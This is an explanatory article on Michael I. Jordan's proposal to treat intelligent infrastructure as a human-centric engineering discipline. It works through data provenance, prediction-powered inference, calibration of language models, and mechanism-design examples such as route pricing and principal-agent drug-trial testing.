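# Michael I. Jordan's proposal for intelligent infrastructure as a human-centric engineering discipline

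## What Jordan proposes and where the idea came from

Intelligent infrastructure (II) is Michael I. Jordan's name for a web of computation, data and physical things that supports human life across a society, in fields such as medicine, transport and finance. Jordan, a machine-learning researcher, has argued since 2018 that building such systems safely is the main task of information technology today. He thinks this task needs its own branch of engineering, much as building bridges came to need civil engineering, and that it is a better aim than building machines that think like people.

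Jordan took a doctorate in cognitive science in 1985 under the psychologist David Rumelhart, and his early neural networks (programs made of many simple connected units whose connection strengths change with training) were models of human cognition. Later he moved toward statistics. In 1991 he and three colleagues published a method that divides a task among several small learners and coordinates them, and in 2003 he co-wrote a paper on a method for finding the themes in a collection of documents. In *Michael I. Jordan on AI's Knowledge Problem*, a November 2026 episode of the podcast Scaling Theory, he said that he never set out to study "intelligence", and that his idea of how a group can outperform its members came more from economics than from ant colonies. He is now a senior researcher in Paris at Inria, the French national institute for computer science, and professor emeritus at Berkeley.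 The sponsors of his Inria chair, "Markets and Learning", include an electricity company, a telephone company and the French railways.

Machine learning means getting a program to improve at a task from data, without hand-written rules for every case. Most current systems make a prediction, measure the error, adjust their internal numbers (parameters) slightly to reduce it, and repeat this over an enormous number of examples. A large language model (LLM) is trained the same way on huge amounts of text, so it learns to predict and produce language. Jordan (2025) argues in *A Collectivist, Economic Perspective on AI* that LLMs continue the machine-learning tradition and that the main novelty was the data. He argues that the 1950s phrase "artificial intelligence" came back into fashion because the output read like human language. The term artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a proposed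 system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, came with it. Jordan dismissed AGI as "a PR term" in Machine Learning Street Talk's interview *Intelligence is collective, not artificial* (2026).

### The 2018 essay

Jordan published "Artificial Intelligence: The Revolution Hasn't Happened Yet" on the blogging platform Medium. New Savanna's *AI as Engineering Discipline* (2018), a blog post that excerpted the essay, dates it to 19 April 2018. Harvard Data Science Review republished it on 1 July 2019 with a rejoinder from Jordan and eleven commentaries, including ones by the roboticist Rodney Brooks and the statistician David Donoho. The essay opens with doctors using outdated statistics to interpret a prenatal ultrasound scan. Jordan complains that people use the label "AI" for three different aims.

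Human-imitative AI is the aim of building a machine with human-like intelligence, such as a program that people mistake for a person in conversation. Intelligence augmentation (IA) uses computation and data to extend what people can do. A search engine extends memory, and a translation program extends the ability to communicate. Jordan's example of intelligent infrastructure (II) is a medical system for a whole society, in which data flow between doctors and the devices in and around human bodies. The system would combine blood tests, genetics and the research literature, so that evidence from one group of patients could guide the care of others. Jordan argued that success at imitating human intelligence is neither sufficient nor necessary for achieving IA or II.

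Jordan treats II as a subject of its own because it raises problems that the designer of a single artificial mind rarely faces. Knowledge in such a system is spread across many places, changes quickly and is not consistent overall. For example, two hospitals may hold different medication lists for the same patient, with no master copy to show which is right. Decisions also have deadlines. The heavy computation happens in the cloud (distant data centers), but a car has to brake immediately, so designers must divide the work between the cloud and local devices.

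The data are also uneven, with a few individuals generating a great deal and most generating very little. A model with good average accuracy may therefore have almost no data on a particular patient. Much of the useful data belongs to organizations that have reasons not to share it, because they compete with one another or work under different rules. Finally, people and firms contribute data and effort when they benefit from doing so, so Jordan wanted the design to include incentives and prices as well as statistics and computing.

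### Why a branch of engineering

People built bridges long before civil engineering existed, and some collapsed for unforeseen reasons. Jordan claims that societies now build large data systems the same way, assembling working parts ad hoc and discovering flaws when they cause damage. Just as civil and chemical engineering grew out of physics and chemistry, the discipline he proposes would grow out of ideas that took shape in the twentieth century, such as information, algorithm, uncertainty and inference. In a recorded conversation, AIhub's *What is AI?* (2021), Jordan likened the systems he had in mind to planetary-scale factories with flows, values and decisions running through them.

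A discipline would provide principles of analysis, for predicting how a design will behave before anyone depends on it, and principles of design, for building a system that meets a goal. Jordan particularly emphasizes modular parts. If each part behaves in a known way and connects clearly to its neighbors, engineers can build a large system piece by piece and trace a failure to the part that caused it. Regulators and other outsiders can also take part in the system's development.

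Engineers do not need to understand the inside of every part. On Machine Learning Street Talk, Jordan gives the example of a bank that refuses a loan based on the output of a large opaque model. A diagram of the model's internal circuits would be useless to the applicant. The bank could instead add a second, simple component that finds perhaps fifty past applicants whom the model treats as similar to this one and shows which of them got loans, so the applicant can see what to change.

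Jordan says AI is far from having such design concepts and that "we are winging it." Electrical engineers had Maxwell's equations, which describe how electric and magnetic fields behave, and chemical engineers had Schrödinger's equation, which describes how matter behaves at the atomic scale. These equations guided engineers toward simplifications they could trust, and Jordan writes that AI has no equivalent.

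Chemical engineering, however, predates Schrödinger's equation. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had been teaching the subject since 1888, and Schrödinger published his equation in 1926. Jordan had told AIhub that the science was not all worked out when people started building chemical factories, and that some of the knowledge came from trying things and failing. So a discipline can form without a master equation, although its designers then have no general way to know which simplifications are safe. The closest candidate for such an equation in Jordan's recent remarks is game theory, the mathematics of strategic behavior. On Machine Learning Street Talk he compared it to Newton's law F = ma. One writes down the players, their options and their interests, then calculates the equilibrium, where no player gains by changing only their own choice. The equilibrium is a prediction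 of what people will do, and Jordan conceded that it does not always fit real behavior.

Jordan calls the discipline human-centric because so much of its data comes from people and is about them, and for the same reason he wanted the social sciences and humanities involved from the start. The 2025 paper sets stricter requirements for designers. They should make social welfare, the combined benefit to all participants, a goal from the outset, and accept people's own goals as they are, which in Jordan's words are "to be understood and respected, not designed".

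### Cybernetics, control theory and logistics

Jordan traces this idea mainly to Norbert Wiener's cybernetics rather than to John McCarthy's AI. Wiener, an MIT mathematician, founded cybernetics in the 1940s as the study of control and communication in machines and living things. Its central idea is feedback, in which a system measures the result of one action and uses it to correct the next, as a thermostat does. McCarthy coined "artificial intelligence" in the 1950s for a research program centered on logic. In High Signal's *AI at Planetary Scale*, a podcast interview, Jordan says McCarthy wanted a new name partly because he disliked Wiener and his kind of mathematics. The approach that eventually worked used large networks to process numerical data with statistical methods, which is much closer to Wiener's work. On this reading, Wiener's program succeeded under the name McCarthy gave to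 his own. IA traces back to Douglas Engelbart, the computer scientist who invented the mouse.

The history of backpropagation is Jordan's best evidence. Backpropagation is the standard way of working out how much each parameter in a neural network contributed to the final error, and it made Rumelhart famous in the 1980s. Jordan told AIhub that control theorists already had the mathematics in the 1960s, under the name of co-state equations. Suppose a spacecraft passes through states x₁, x₂ and so on, where each state depends on the one before through a function f, and only the final state carries a cost. Let λₜ measure how strongly that final cost depends on xₜ. Then

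λₜ = (∂f/∂xₜ)ᵀ λₜ₊₁,

so an engineer can start at the end of the flight and calculate backward to see how each earlier moment affected the result. Replace moments in the flight with layers in a network and the same recursion gives backpropagation.

Stephen José Hanson, the psychologist in that conversation, had written a rebuttal to the 2018 essay. He objected that Rumelhart had started from a totally different question, how a parallel system passes information, and that the two lines of work had converged. Jordan agreed about Rumelhart's interests. Jordan's point that the mathematics does not come from the brain still holds, but the suggestion that modern machine learning descends from control theory is weaker, since Rumelhart arrived at the method independently.

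Jordan usually illustrates II with air-traffic control. In the essay, he expected road transport to end up more like air-traffic control than like today's loosely connected drivers. He told AIhub that he dislikes the word "autonomy" because planes that each decided where to go would probably create chaos, and he wants machines that communicate and cooperate. In 2026 he added the example of the autopilot, which flies the plane most of the time while a pilot stands ready to step in.

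Jordan's program has developed very little of this into a method. Control theory appears once in the 2025 paper, in a list of fields that took up machine learning, and the paper contains no feedback controller, proof of stability or design for a traffic system. Wiener is an intellectual predecessor, and air-traffic control is an example to imitate. The methods Jordan and his colleagues have developed for the program come from statistics and economics. His work overlaps somewhat with the mathematics of control theory, because he also uses dynamical systems theory to study how several learning agents settle into stable patterns of competition or cooperation.

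Jordan uses logistics as a working example. He recalled on Machine Learning Street Talk that when he visited Amazon around 2000, the company was using large amounts of data to model its supply chain with random forests, which combine the answers of many decision trees. The models could predict, for instance, that certain ships would run late in the Indian Ocean and delay certain parts, and planners could stockpile accordingly. No human could follow the whole calculation. When asked whether such a system understands logistics, Jordan answers "who cares?", because it lowers uncertainty enough for people to build an engineering system around it. He told High Signal that the work ran on tens of thousands of linked computers, an early form of the cloud.

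This is a recollection without figures for accuracy or savings. It is also a fairly easy case of II, because Amazon held the data and could act on the forecasts itself. The example is useful for understanding timely prediction, but it shows almost nothing about how to get competitors to share data.

### From infrastructure to a collectivist perspective

Incentives came last on Jordan's 2018 list but now make up much of his proposal. He titled his 2019 rejoinder "Dr. AI or: How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love Economics". In the Center for Data Innovation's *5 Qs for Dr. Michael I. Jordan* (2020), he said AI needed more from microeconomics and market design to give meaning and context to flows of data. He then joined a group that included the economists Daron Acemoglu and Glen Weyl to write *How AI Fails Us* (Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues, 2021), which criticizes the dominant vision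 of AI for treating intelligence as autonomous when it is social and relational.

By 2025 Jordan had replaced the phrase "intelligent infrastructure" with "a collectivist, economic perspective" in the main statement of his position, though he still hoped for a human-centric engineering field. "Collectivist" refers to systems that take their inputs from billions of people and ought to serve billions, not to a political position. An LLM is an example because its users deal indirectly with the vast number of people whose writing went into it. Jordan thinks comparing an LLM to a culture is as reasonable as comparing it to a person, and he considers markets intelligent too. In the abstract for an Oxford lecture, Jordan (2026) described intelligence as belonging to the overall system as much as to the individual agents.

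In the 2025 paper, Jordan proposes that designers combine three styles of thinking. Computational thinking, a term from the computer scientist Jeannette Wing, covers abstraction and modular design. Inferential thinking means reasoning from available data to unseen cases and measuring the uncertainty. Economic thinking deals with incentives and equilibria.

Jordan separates the first two with a pair of databases. A bank that wants the average balance of its clients needs only the clients in its records. A hospital that wants to know whether a treatment will help a new patient has to reason about the population from which its past patients came, and about how they ended up in the records. Privacy brings the two styles together. Call the answer computed from the stored records y, the answer after the hospital adds random noise to protect its patients ỹ, and the true answer for the population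 y*. Keeping ỹ close to y while guaranteeing privacy is a computational problem, and getting y close to y* is an inferential one. The new patient needs ỹ close to y*, and

|ỹ − y*| ≤ |ỹ − y| + |y − y*|,

so a designer has to keep both errors small at once. Economic thinking enters when whoever supplies the records has a stake in the answer. A hospital whose funding depends on its results has a reason to send the flattering cases, and collecting more records from that hospital does not fix the problem.

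Universities already teach these styles in pairs. Machine learning combines computation with inference, econometrics combines economics with inference, and algorithmic game theory, which has concentrated on problems such as auction design, combines computation with economics. Jordan says a field that combines all three is missing, though he grants that his sketch is rough and has notable counterexamples. Operations research, the mathematical study of planning and logistics, seems to be one of them. Jordan told High Signal that people in that field often study all three, so the gap may be narrower than his diagram suggests.

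His remedy is a shared education built on the three styles, a "middle kingdom" between engineering and the humanities that would give both sides enough common language to work together. On Machine Learning Street Talk he called it the liberal arts of the era, and admitted that colleagues in the humanities might disagree. Part of it has a precedent at Berkeley. In 2021 Jordan, Ani Adhikari and John DeNero wrote in Harvard Data Science Review about interleaving computational and inferential thinking in the university's undergraduate data science teaching. The 2025 paper adds economics to that pair but does not lay out a syllabus.

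## Tracking where data comes from and how far to trust it

### White spots on a scan

Jordan opens his 2018 essay with his own family's prenatal scan. A geneticist pointed to white spots around the heart of the fetus and said they were markers for Down syndrome, putting the risk at 1 in 20. Amniocentesis, which uses a needle to draw fluid from the womb, would give a definite answer but had about a 1 in 300 chance of killing the fetus. Jordan traced the 1 in 20 to a British study from about ten years earlier. The clinic's machine had a higher resolution than the study's, so he suspected that the spots were noise the older machine would not have shown. The geneticist replied that this would explain why Down syndrome diagnoses had gone up when the new machine arrived. The couple declined the amniocentesis and had a healthy daughter.

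Jordan concluded that many thousands of people worldwide had received the same diagnosis that day, and that some babies had died needlessly after the procedure. He inferred these deaths from his own rough calculation and does not cite a count.

Some illustrative numbers show how a new machine could have this effect. Suppose 1 fetus in 1,000 has Down syndrome, and the old machine shows spots in 21% of affected pregnancies and 0.4% of unaffected ones. Out of 100,000 pregnancies, 100 are affected, and 21 of those show spots. About 400 of the 99,900 unaffected pregnancies show them too. When spots appear, the risk of Down syndrome is therefore about 21 in 421, or 1 in 20.

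Now suppose the new machine independently adds noise spots to 12% of all scans. Spots then appear in 1 − 0.79 × 0.88 = 30.48% of affected pregnancies and 1 − 0.996 × 0.88 = 12.352% of unaffected ones, so

P(affected | spot) = (0.001 × 0.3048) / (0.001 × 0.3048 + 0.999 × 0.12352) ≈ 1/406.

Many parents would accept a 1 in 300 risk of losing the fetus to find out whether it has the condition if the chance is 1 in 20. But when the chance is 1 in 406, amniocentesis is more likely to kill the fetus than the fetus is to have the condition. If every woman with a spot had the procedure, expected losses in this example would rise from about 1.4 to 41 per 100,000 pregnancies.

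The medical name for such a spot is an echogenic intracardiac focus. According to *Segmental aneuploidies in fetuses with isolated echogenic intracardiac focus*, it is probably a small calcium deposit, does not affect the heart's function and usually disappears by the third trimester. Published estimates of the share of fetuses with a spot range from 0.86% to 30%. Differences in equipment could explain part of that range, but ethnic group also affects the frequency. A Welsh study of 30,078 pregnant women, *Prevalence of defined ultrasound findings of unknown significance* (2015), found spots in 43.7 of every 1,000 single pregnancies. That is about ten times the rate in the example before the new machine arrives.

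The spots are also weaker evidence of Down syndrome than the geneticist's figure of 1 in 20 suggests. *Segmental aneuploidies* cites a 4.8-fold increase in risk among high-risk women, and *Influence of Second-Trimester Ultrasound Markers for Down Syndrome in Pregnant Women* cites an estimate that one ultrasound marker of any kind doubles the risk. From a starting risk of 1 in 1,000, these factors give about 1 in 200 and 1 in 500. A factor of 4.8 gives 1 in 20 only if the starting risk is about 1 in 96, which is plausible for a mother of around 40. The literature therefore supports Jordan's conclusion that a spot alone means little, but gives less support to his claim that the new machine was to blame.

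A better test now reads fragments of fetal DNA in the mother's blood. A November 2026 review, *Modernizing reporting and communication of isolated echogenic intracardiac foci*, puts the remaining risk of Down syndrome after a low-risk result below 1 in 10,000, and a spot with no other findings then needs no follow-up. It is less clear what the spots mean for the infant's later health, which is why Jones, Battaglia and colleagues (2024) reviewed 19 papers from nine countries in *Echogenic intracardiac foci detection and location in the second-trimester ultrasound*.

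### Provenance

Jordan calls the missing information provenance, meaning where data came from, what was inferred from it, and whether that inference applies to the present case. In the ultrasound story, a statistician happened to be in the room and looked up the study. A medical system for a whole society would have to make this check for every patient. It could store the machine's resolution and the study's date with the 1 in 20 figure, and warn a clinic if its scanner had a different resolution.

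In Jordan's pair of databases, the bank needs only a correct analysis of its own records, while the hospital has to reason about new patients. The British researchers may have analyzed their records perfectly, but the ultrasound figure failed at the hospital's task. For that task, a designer has to ask whether the process that produced the records still works the same way, because a new scanner changes that process even if the patients stay the same.

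Analysts usually express the remaining uncertainty as a confidence interval, a range computed by a method that covers the true value in a stated share of repeated samples, usually 95%. If 54% of 400 randomly chosen patients recovered, the 95% interval is 0.54 ± 0.05. Jordan points out that the original patients may be dead while their children still have an interest in keeping the records private. Suppose the hospital protects the records by adding random noise with a standard deviation (a measure of typical spread) of 0.02 to the reported recovery rate. The interval should then widen to about ±0.06, and an analyst who does not know about the noise will report one that is too narrow.

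The interval should also widen as the data age. On Machine Learning Street Talk, Jordan imagines a doctor who quotes the survival odds for an operation and then mentions that the data are ten years old. A sensible patient becomes less sure, but the standard formula gives the same interval for old data as for new. Jordan wants data to be tagged with their age and the calculation to take that age into account. One way to do this is to assume that the true recovery rate drifts. If it typically moves by one percentage point a year, in either direction at random, ten years of drift widen an interval of ±0.05 to about ±0.08. Working out how fast the rate drifts is the hard part, and it requires fresh data.

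### Prediction-powered inference

Many of the numbers in these systems will be predictions from models whose workings nobody can follow. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023), a *Science* paper that Jordan co-authored, gives a way to use such predictions without trusting them. The method combines many predictions with a few trusted measurements to get valid confidence intervals.

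Take a hospital that wants to know what share of its 1,000,000 archived scans show a certain condition. A model has read all of them, and radiologists have read a separate random sample of 400 from the same population. The hospital first averages the model's predictions on the million scans and gets 0.62. On the 400 labeled scans, it subtracts the model's prediction from the radiologists' answer each time and averages the differences. This gives −0.08, so the model says "yes" too often. Adding the two numbers gives 0.54. As a formula, with N unlabeled cases x̃ᵢ, n labeled cases (xᵢ, yᵢ) and a model f, the estimate is

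θ̂ = (1/N) Σ f(x̃ᵢ) + (1/n) Σ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ)).

The model's bias cancels. Because both samples come from the same population, the average prediction has the same expected value in each. It enters once with a plus and once with a minus, which leaves the expected value of y. This works for any model, even a terrible one, as long as the model did not learn from these cases. A bad model only makes the interval wider, because the variance is

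Var(θ̂) = Var(f)/N + Var(y − f)/n.

With a million scans, the first term is negligible, so if the errors have a standard deviation of 0.3, the 95% interval is 0.54 ± 1.96 × 0.3/√400, or about ±0.03. Without the model, the radiologists' 400 answers would give about ±0.05, and they would have to read around 1,100 scans to reach ±0.03. Using only the model's predictions would give a very narrow interval around the wrong value, 0.62 ± 0.001.

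The gain depends on the errors varying less than the outcomes do. Angelopoulos and colleagues calculate how accurate the model must be for yes-or-no outcomes when it is equally likely to err in either direction. If half the cases are "yes", the model must be wrong less than 25% of the time to help. If only 10% are "yes", the limit falls to about 9.5%.

The formula for a mean is old, and Angelopoulos and colleagues acknowledge that survey statisticians call it the difference estimator. They extended the idea to medians, regression coefficients and many other quantities, for any model trained on separate data. In the 2025 paper, Jordan makes the method part of his larger plan, in which people use their local measurements to correct a general model that somebody else built. A rural clinic, for instance, could do this by labeling a few hundred of its own scans, without seeing the model's training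 data.

### The AlphaFold experiment

AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system, predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein. Some stretches of protein, called intrinsically disordered regions, have no fixed shape. Angelopoulos and colleagues asked whether phosphorylation, the attachment of a phosphate group to a protein, occurs more often in these regions. Biologists had already studied the question by treating AlphaFold-based predictions of disorder as if they were measurements.

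The quantity of interest is an odds ratio. Let μ₁ be the share of phosphorylated sites that lie in disordered regions and μ₀ the share for other sites. Then

θ = [μ₁/(1 − μ₁)] / [μ₀/(1 − μ₀)],

and a value of 1 means no association. The researchers had 10,803 data points for which they knew the true answer. In each of 100 trials they kept the labels for a random sample, hid the rest and compared three intervals. The one from predictions alone was far too narrow and substantially overestimated the odds ratio. The one from labels alone was often so wide that it included 1. The prediction-powered interval was narrower than the labels-only one at every sample size. To show that the odds ratio was above 1, the new method needed 316 labels and the labels-only method needed 799.

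The savings varied a lot from task to task. The last two rows of the table come from tests in which the researchers deliberately weakened the method.

| Claim to establish | Labels needed with predictions | Labels needed without |
|---|---|---|
| Phosphorylated sites are more often disordered | 316 | 799 |
| More than 20% of galaxies have spiral arms | 189 | 449 |
| Median gene expression in yeast exceeds a set level | 764 | 900 |
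| The Amazon lost forest between 2000 and 2015 | 21 | 35 |
| The same forest claim, with a less accurate model | 40 | 35 |
| The same protein claim, with only 1,000 unlabeled cases | 869 | 652 |

On Machine Learning Street Talk, Jordan told this story with AlphaFold's 200 million predicted proteins, a much larger set than the experiment used. He suggested that AlphaFold does badly here because disordered proteins are hard to crystallize and so were probably rare in its training data. That may be right, but the experiment does not test it. AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape, and the researchers used a second, simple model to turn that shape into a probability of disorder, so some of the bias could have come from the second model. AlphaFold does give a confidence score for each position in a protein, although Jordan said it gives no error bars. It does not give an error bar for the odds ratio,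 which it was not designed to estimate.

### What the guarantee assumes

The labeled cases have to come from the population of interest. Suppose the radiologists' 400 scans came from an old machine, and the model's average error on scans from the new one is −0.15 instead of −0.08. The hospital would still report 0.54 ± 0.03, and nothing in the calculation would show that the true share was 0.47.

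If the analyst knows how the populations differ, they can sometimes correct for it. In one test on census data, Angelopoulos and colleagues gave more weight to underrepresented groups. In another, they used labeled images from 2013 to count plankton in 2014, after the proportion of plankton among the particles had changed. Each correction requires an assumption about what stayed the same. For the plankton count, they assumed that each type of particle still looked the same to the camera, which could be false if the camera were replaced.

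Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, tested what happens when the assumptions fail. They used 46,418 housing records with known prices to estimate how price relates to income, nighttime lights and road length. In one test, they trained the model on the same labeled houses they later used to correct it. The errors on those houses looked too small, and intervals that should have covered the truth 90% of the time did so only about half the time for income and nighttime lights. When they trained the model on separate houses, coverage returned to about 90%. In another test, expensive houses were up to ten times as likely to be labeled. All the methods gave biased estimates, including the ordinary one that uses only the labels.

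An analyst usually cannot detect either problem from the data. Song and colleagues therefore recommend documenting where a model came from and what data it was trained on. This is difficult with a large commercial model, because outsiders often cannot find out whether their labeled cases were in its training data. Prediction-powered inference lets people use a model they do not understand, but they still need to know the history of the model and of their labels. Companies that supply labels may also have a stake in the result.

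Much of the work since 2023 has tried to get more precision out of each label. A popular version multiplies every prediction by a number λ, where λ = 1 gives the original method and λ = 0 ignores the model. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) uses this version to evaluate systems with fewer human judgments, and notes that the estimate stays unbiased for any fixed λ. With a well-chosen λ, the variance is also no higher than with labels alone. In practice analysts estimate λ from the data, which is riskier with small samples. Song and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Mani and colleagues that, for normally distributed data, the method helps only if the correlation between predictions and truth exceeds 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of labels. This threshold is about 0.05 with 400 labels and 0.35 with ten.

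Other papers help researchers plan a study. *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (2026) covers how to spend a limited labeling budget and reuses the AlphaFold question as a test. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) includes free software and case studies on single cells, a US health survey and skin images. *Prediction-Augmented Trees for Reliable Statistical Inference* (2025) describes a tree-based method that gave narrower intervals than its baseline for the AlphaFold odds ratio.

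Some extensions relax the assumptions. If no separately trained model exists, analysts can split the labeled data into parts and predict each part with a model trained on the others. If older patients are more likely to have labels, analysts can weight the cases to correct for this, as long as they recorded age. These corrections do not cover the housing test, where the chance of a label depended on the price itself.

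### Do language models have error bars?

In November 2026, according to the summary of his Scaling Theory episode, Jordan argued that LLMs have no error bars, that they sound equally certain whatever you tell them, and that nobody tracks how old or representative their data is. His 2025 paper makes the slightly milder claim that their apparent reasoning about uncertainty is "in part an illusion", because the people who wrote the training text used the language of uncertainty. On Machine Learning Street Talk, he gave the example of asking a model how sure it is of an equation, and he thinks it imitates what people on the internet said when asked the same thing.

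Taken literally, the claim is too strong. An LLM computes a probability for every possible next word, and researchers can check whether such probabilities are calibrated, meaning that answers with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 found that the model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before the final stage of training and less so afterward. In 2022, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found that large models could predict fairly well which questions they would answer correctly, but did so less well on new kinds of task. So the models had usable information about their own uncertainty, at least on familiar questions.

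Jordan's paper cites a 2025 study by Fengfei Sun and colleagues, who tested five LLMs and found all of them overconfident in the answers people see, overestimating the chance that these were right by between 20% and 60%. All of these results are for models that are now old, so they don't tell us how well the models of late 2026 are calibrated. But they show that calibration depends on training and on how the question is asked, so developers can improve it.

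Better calibration would answer only part of Jordan's objection. Suppose a medical model gives every answer 80% confidence and is right 80% of the time. If two thirds of the questions are about common diseases and the rest are about rare ones, it could be right on 95% of the common-disease questions and only 50% of the others. The model is calibrated overall, but its confidence figure is badly misleading for a patient with a rare disease. Jordan expects this problem to be worst in science, where people ask about topics the training data barely covers.

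One remedy is conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses a model's outputs and requires no knowledge of its internals. The user takes questions with known answers and scores each correct answer by how unlikely it was according to the model. The user then sets a cutoff that about 95% of these scores fall within. For a new question, the method returns every answer whose score is within the cutoff, so a hard question may produce a long list. The list contains the correct answer at least 95% of the time on average.

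Jordan considers the method valuable but points out that it assumes exchangeability, meaning that shuffling the old and new questions together should make no statistical difference. A hospital that set its cutoff using last year's patients would have to recheck it after buying a new scanner.

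## Building incentives and markets into data systems

Jordan regards markets as a form of intelligence. He likes to imagine a Martian scanning the Earth for intelligence. The Martian might pick out human brains, but it might also notice that enough food reaches a city of millions every day, although nobody runs the whole supply. This system adapts when a harvest fails or tastes change, works for villages and for continents, and is thousands of years old. A computer could also carry out its rules about who makes an offer, who accepts and who pays, so Jordan treats economics as a source of algorithms. He points out that economists already design such procedures and call them "mechanisms".

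The food supply also shows that markets respond to needs only as far as people can pay. The economist Amartya Sen argued in 1981 that the supply of food during the Bengal famine of 1943 was only slightly below normal, and that most victims starved because they could not afford it.

### Advice that fails when everyone follows it

Jordan's everyday example is a route app. Each driver asks for the fastest way to the airport, the app gives all of them the same answer, and the road jams. Suppose 1,000 drivers can take a side road, which always takes 30 minutes, or a highway, which takes 10 minutes when empty and one minute more for every 40 cars on it. If the app sends everyone to the highway, the trip takes 35 minutes. If drivers then switch roads until nobody can gain by switching, they reach an equilibrium with 800 cars on the highway. Both roads then take 30 minutes, so nobody arrives sooner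 than if the highway did not exist. The average trip is shortest, at 26 minutes, when 400 cars use the highway and the highway trip takes 20 minutes.

The app then has to choose which 400 drivers get the fast road. It has no data on who has a plane to catch, and every driver has a reason to claim to be in a hurry. In Jordan's version, the app puts a price on the fast route, and drivers reveal their urgency by paying or declining. The app can raise the price until only 400 drivers will pay it.

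Willingness to pay depends on wealth as well as urgency, so a rich tourist may outbid a nurse for road space when the nurse will lose her job if she is late. One partial remedy is to give bidders an artificial currency. Feeding America, a US network of food banks, has let its members bid for donated food this way since 2005, and it gives more of the currency to food banks in poorer areas. A city could hand out road credits in the same way, but officials would have to decide who needs more of them.

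A simple rule can sometimes spread a group out without any prices. In the 2025 paper, mice look for food in two places, one of which has twice as much as the other. For illustration, suppose there are 30 mice, with 20 units of food on the left and 10 on the right, and each mouse eats one unit. A mouse that optimizes for itself, ignoring the others, always goes left. If all 30 do this, 20 eat and the food on the right goes to waste. If each mouse instead goes left with probability 2/3, the number on the left averages 20 but is typically off by about two. Each surplus mouse on one side leaves a unit uneaten on the other, so about 28 mice eat on average.

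Animals and people often behave like this. Psychologists call it probability matching and usually regard it as an error, which it is for a lone gambler in a casino. In Thriving on Overload's podcast interview *Michael I. Jordan on a collectivist perspective on AI* (2025), Jordan uses ducks instead of mice as his example and argues that the behavior makes sense for animals that evolved in groups.

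On Machine Learning Street Talk, Jordan also called the 2/3 rule an equilibrium. This is almost exactly right if the mice on each side share all the food there. If each mouse eats one unit, it is slightly off, because a mouse that goes left eats about 95% of the time and one that goes right about 90%, so each mouse would gain by going left a little more often. A planner who sent exactly 20 mice left would feed all 30. Jordan rejects that solution for large societies and compared it to the Soviet Union.

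Most machine learning algorithms minimize one measure of error and treat everyone else's behavior as fixed. Jordan says many of his colleagues are very good at optimization but know little about computing equilibria or how an equilibrium shifts when a designer changes the rules.

### Working backward from the outcome

Mechanism design is game theory in reverse, starting with a desired outcome and looking for rules under which self-interested people will produce it. Jordan compares this to bridge-building, which works backward from the goal of a standing bridge to a design that obeys the laws of physics. An auction is a simple mechanism for finding out who values a painting most when every bidder would rather hide how much they value it.

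Participants in large data systems rarely all act at once, so Jordan mostly uses Stackelberg games, in which a leader moves first, anticipating how followers will respond. The leader often faces information asymmetry: the follower knows something relevant that the leader does not. More data may not help, as with the hospital that sends only its flattering cases, but the leader can offer a menu of options, which economists call a contract. For example, an airline does not know which passengers would pay a lot for a flexible ticket, but it can offer several kinds of ticket and let passengers choose.

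### Drug trials as a bet

A drug regulator faces the same problem, because companies know more about their drugs than it does. Bates, Jordan and colleagues (2022), in *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing*, start with a company that can pay $10 million for a trial and will earn $1 billion if the regulator approves the drug. The test has the usual 5% chance of approving a useless drug. A company that knows its drug is useless can then expect a profit of

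0.05 × $1,000 million − $10 million = $40 million,

so it runs the trial. The test also approves 80% of effective drugs, but if companies have 20 useless candidates for every effective one, 56% of the approved drugs will be useless. The statistical test works exactly as designed, and most of the approvals are wrong.

If approval were worth only $100 million, the same company would expect to lose $5 million and would not run the trial. The break-even false-approval rate is the cost of the trial divided by the value of approval. For the $1 billion drug, the regulator can therefore remove the expected profit by cutting the rate to 1% ($10 million ÷ $1 billion). At 0.5%, which Bates and colleagues use as their stricter standard, the company loses $5 million on average.

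They applied this to simplified versions of the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) standards, assuming that trials cost $50 million in total. The table shows the expected profit from a useless drug.

| Standard for approval | Chance that a useless drug passes | If approval earns $1 billion | If it earns $10 billion | If it earns $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both of two trials succeed | 0.0625% | −$49 million | −$44 million | +$13 million |
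| One trial succeeds at a stricter level | 0.5% | −$45 million | $0 | +$450 million |
| Either of two trials succeeds | 4.94% | −$1 million | +$444 million | +$4.9 billion |

The FDA's traditional two-trial standard therefore deters bluffing except for the most profitable drugs. The FDA rarely uses the loosest standard, but it approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab after one successful and one unsuccessful trial.

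A single cutoff is hard to set well because a regulator may not know how much a drug will earn. Bates and colleagues instead let the company choose from a menu of licenses, each of which caps its profit according to the strength of the trial's evidence. Suppose the $10 million trial comes with two options. Option A lets the company earn up to $1 billion if the result is so strong that a useless drug would produce it only 1% of the time. Option B lets it earn up to $200 million for a result that a useless drug would produce 5% of the time. Under either option, a company with a useless drug would earn at most $10 million on average, so it cannot expect to profit after paying for the trial.

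A company with an effective drug will choose between the options based on the size of its market. Suppose the drug has an 80% chance of meeting the 5% standard and, if results follow a normal curve, about a 56% chance of meeting the 1% standard. If the drug could earn $1 billion, the expected profit is about $550 million under option A and $150 million under option B. If it could earn only $200 million, the expected profit is about $100 million under option A and still $150 million under option B. The regulator doesn't need to know the size of the market for each company to pick the test that suits its drug.

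The general rule uses e-values, which are non-negative measures of evidence whose expected value is at most 1 when the hypothesis being tested is true. Here the hypothesis is that the drug is useless. For a useless drug, option A's payoff divided by the cost of the trial is 100 with probability 1% and 0 otherwise, which averages 1. Option B gives 20 with probability 5% and 0 otherwise, which also averages 1. Bates and colleagues prove that a menu makes useless drugs unprofitable exactly when every payoff on it, divided by the cost of the trial, is an e-value. They also prove that only such menus protect a regulator who has no idea what share of the candidates are useless.

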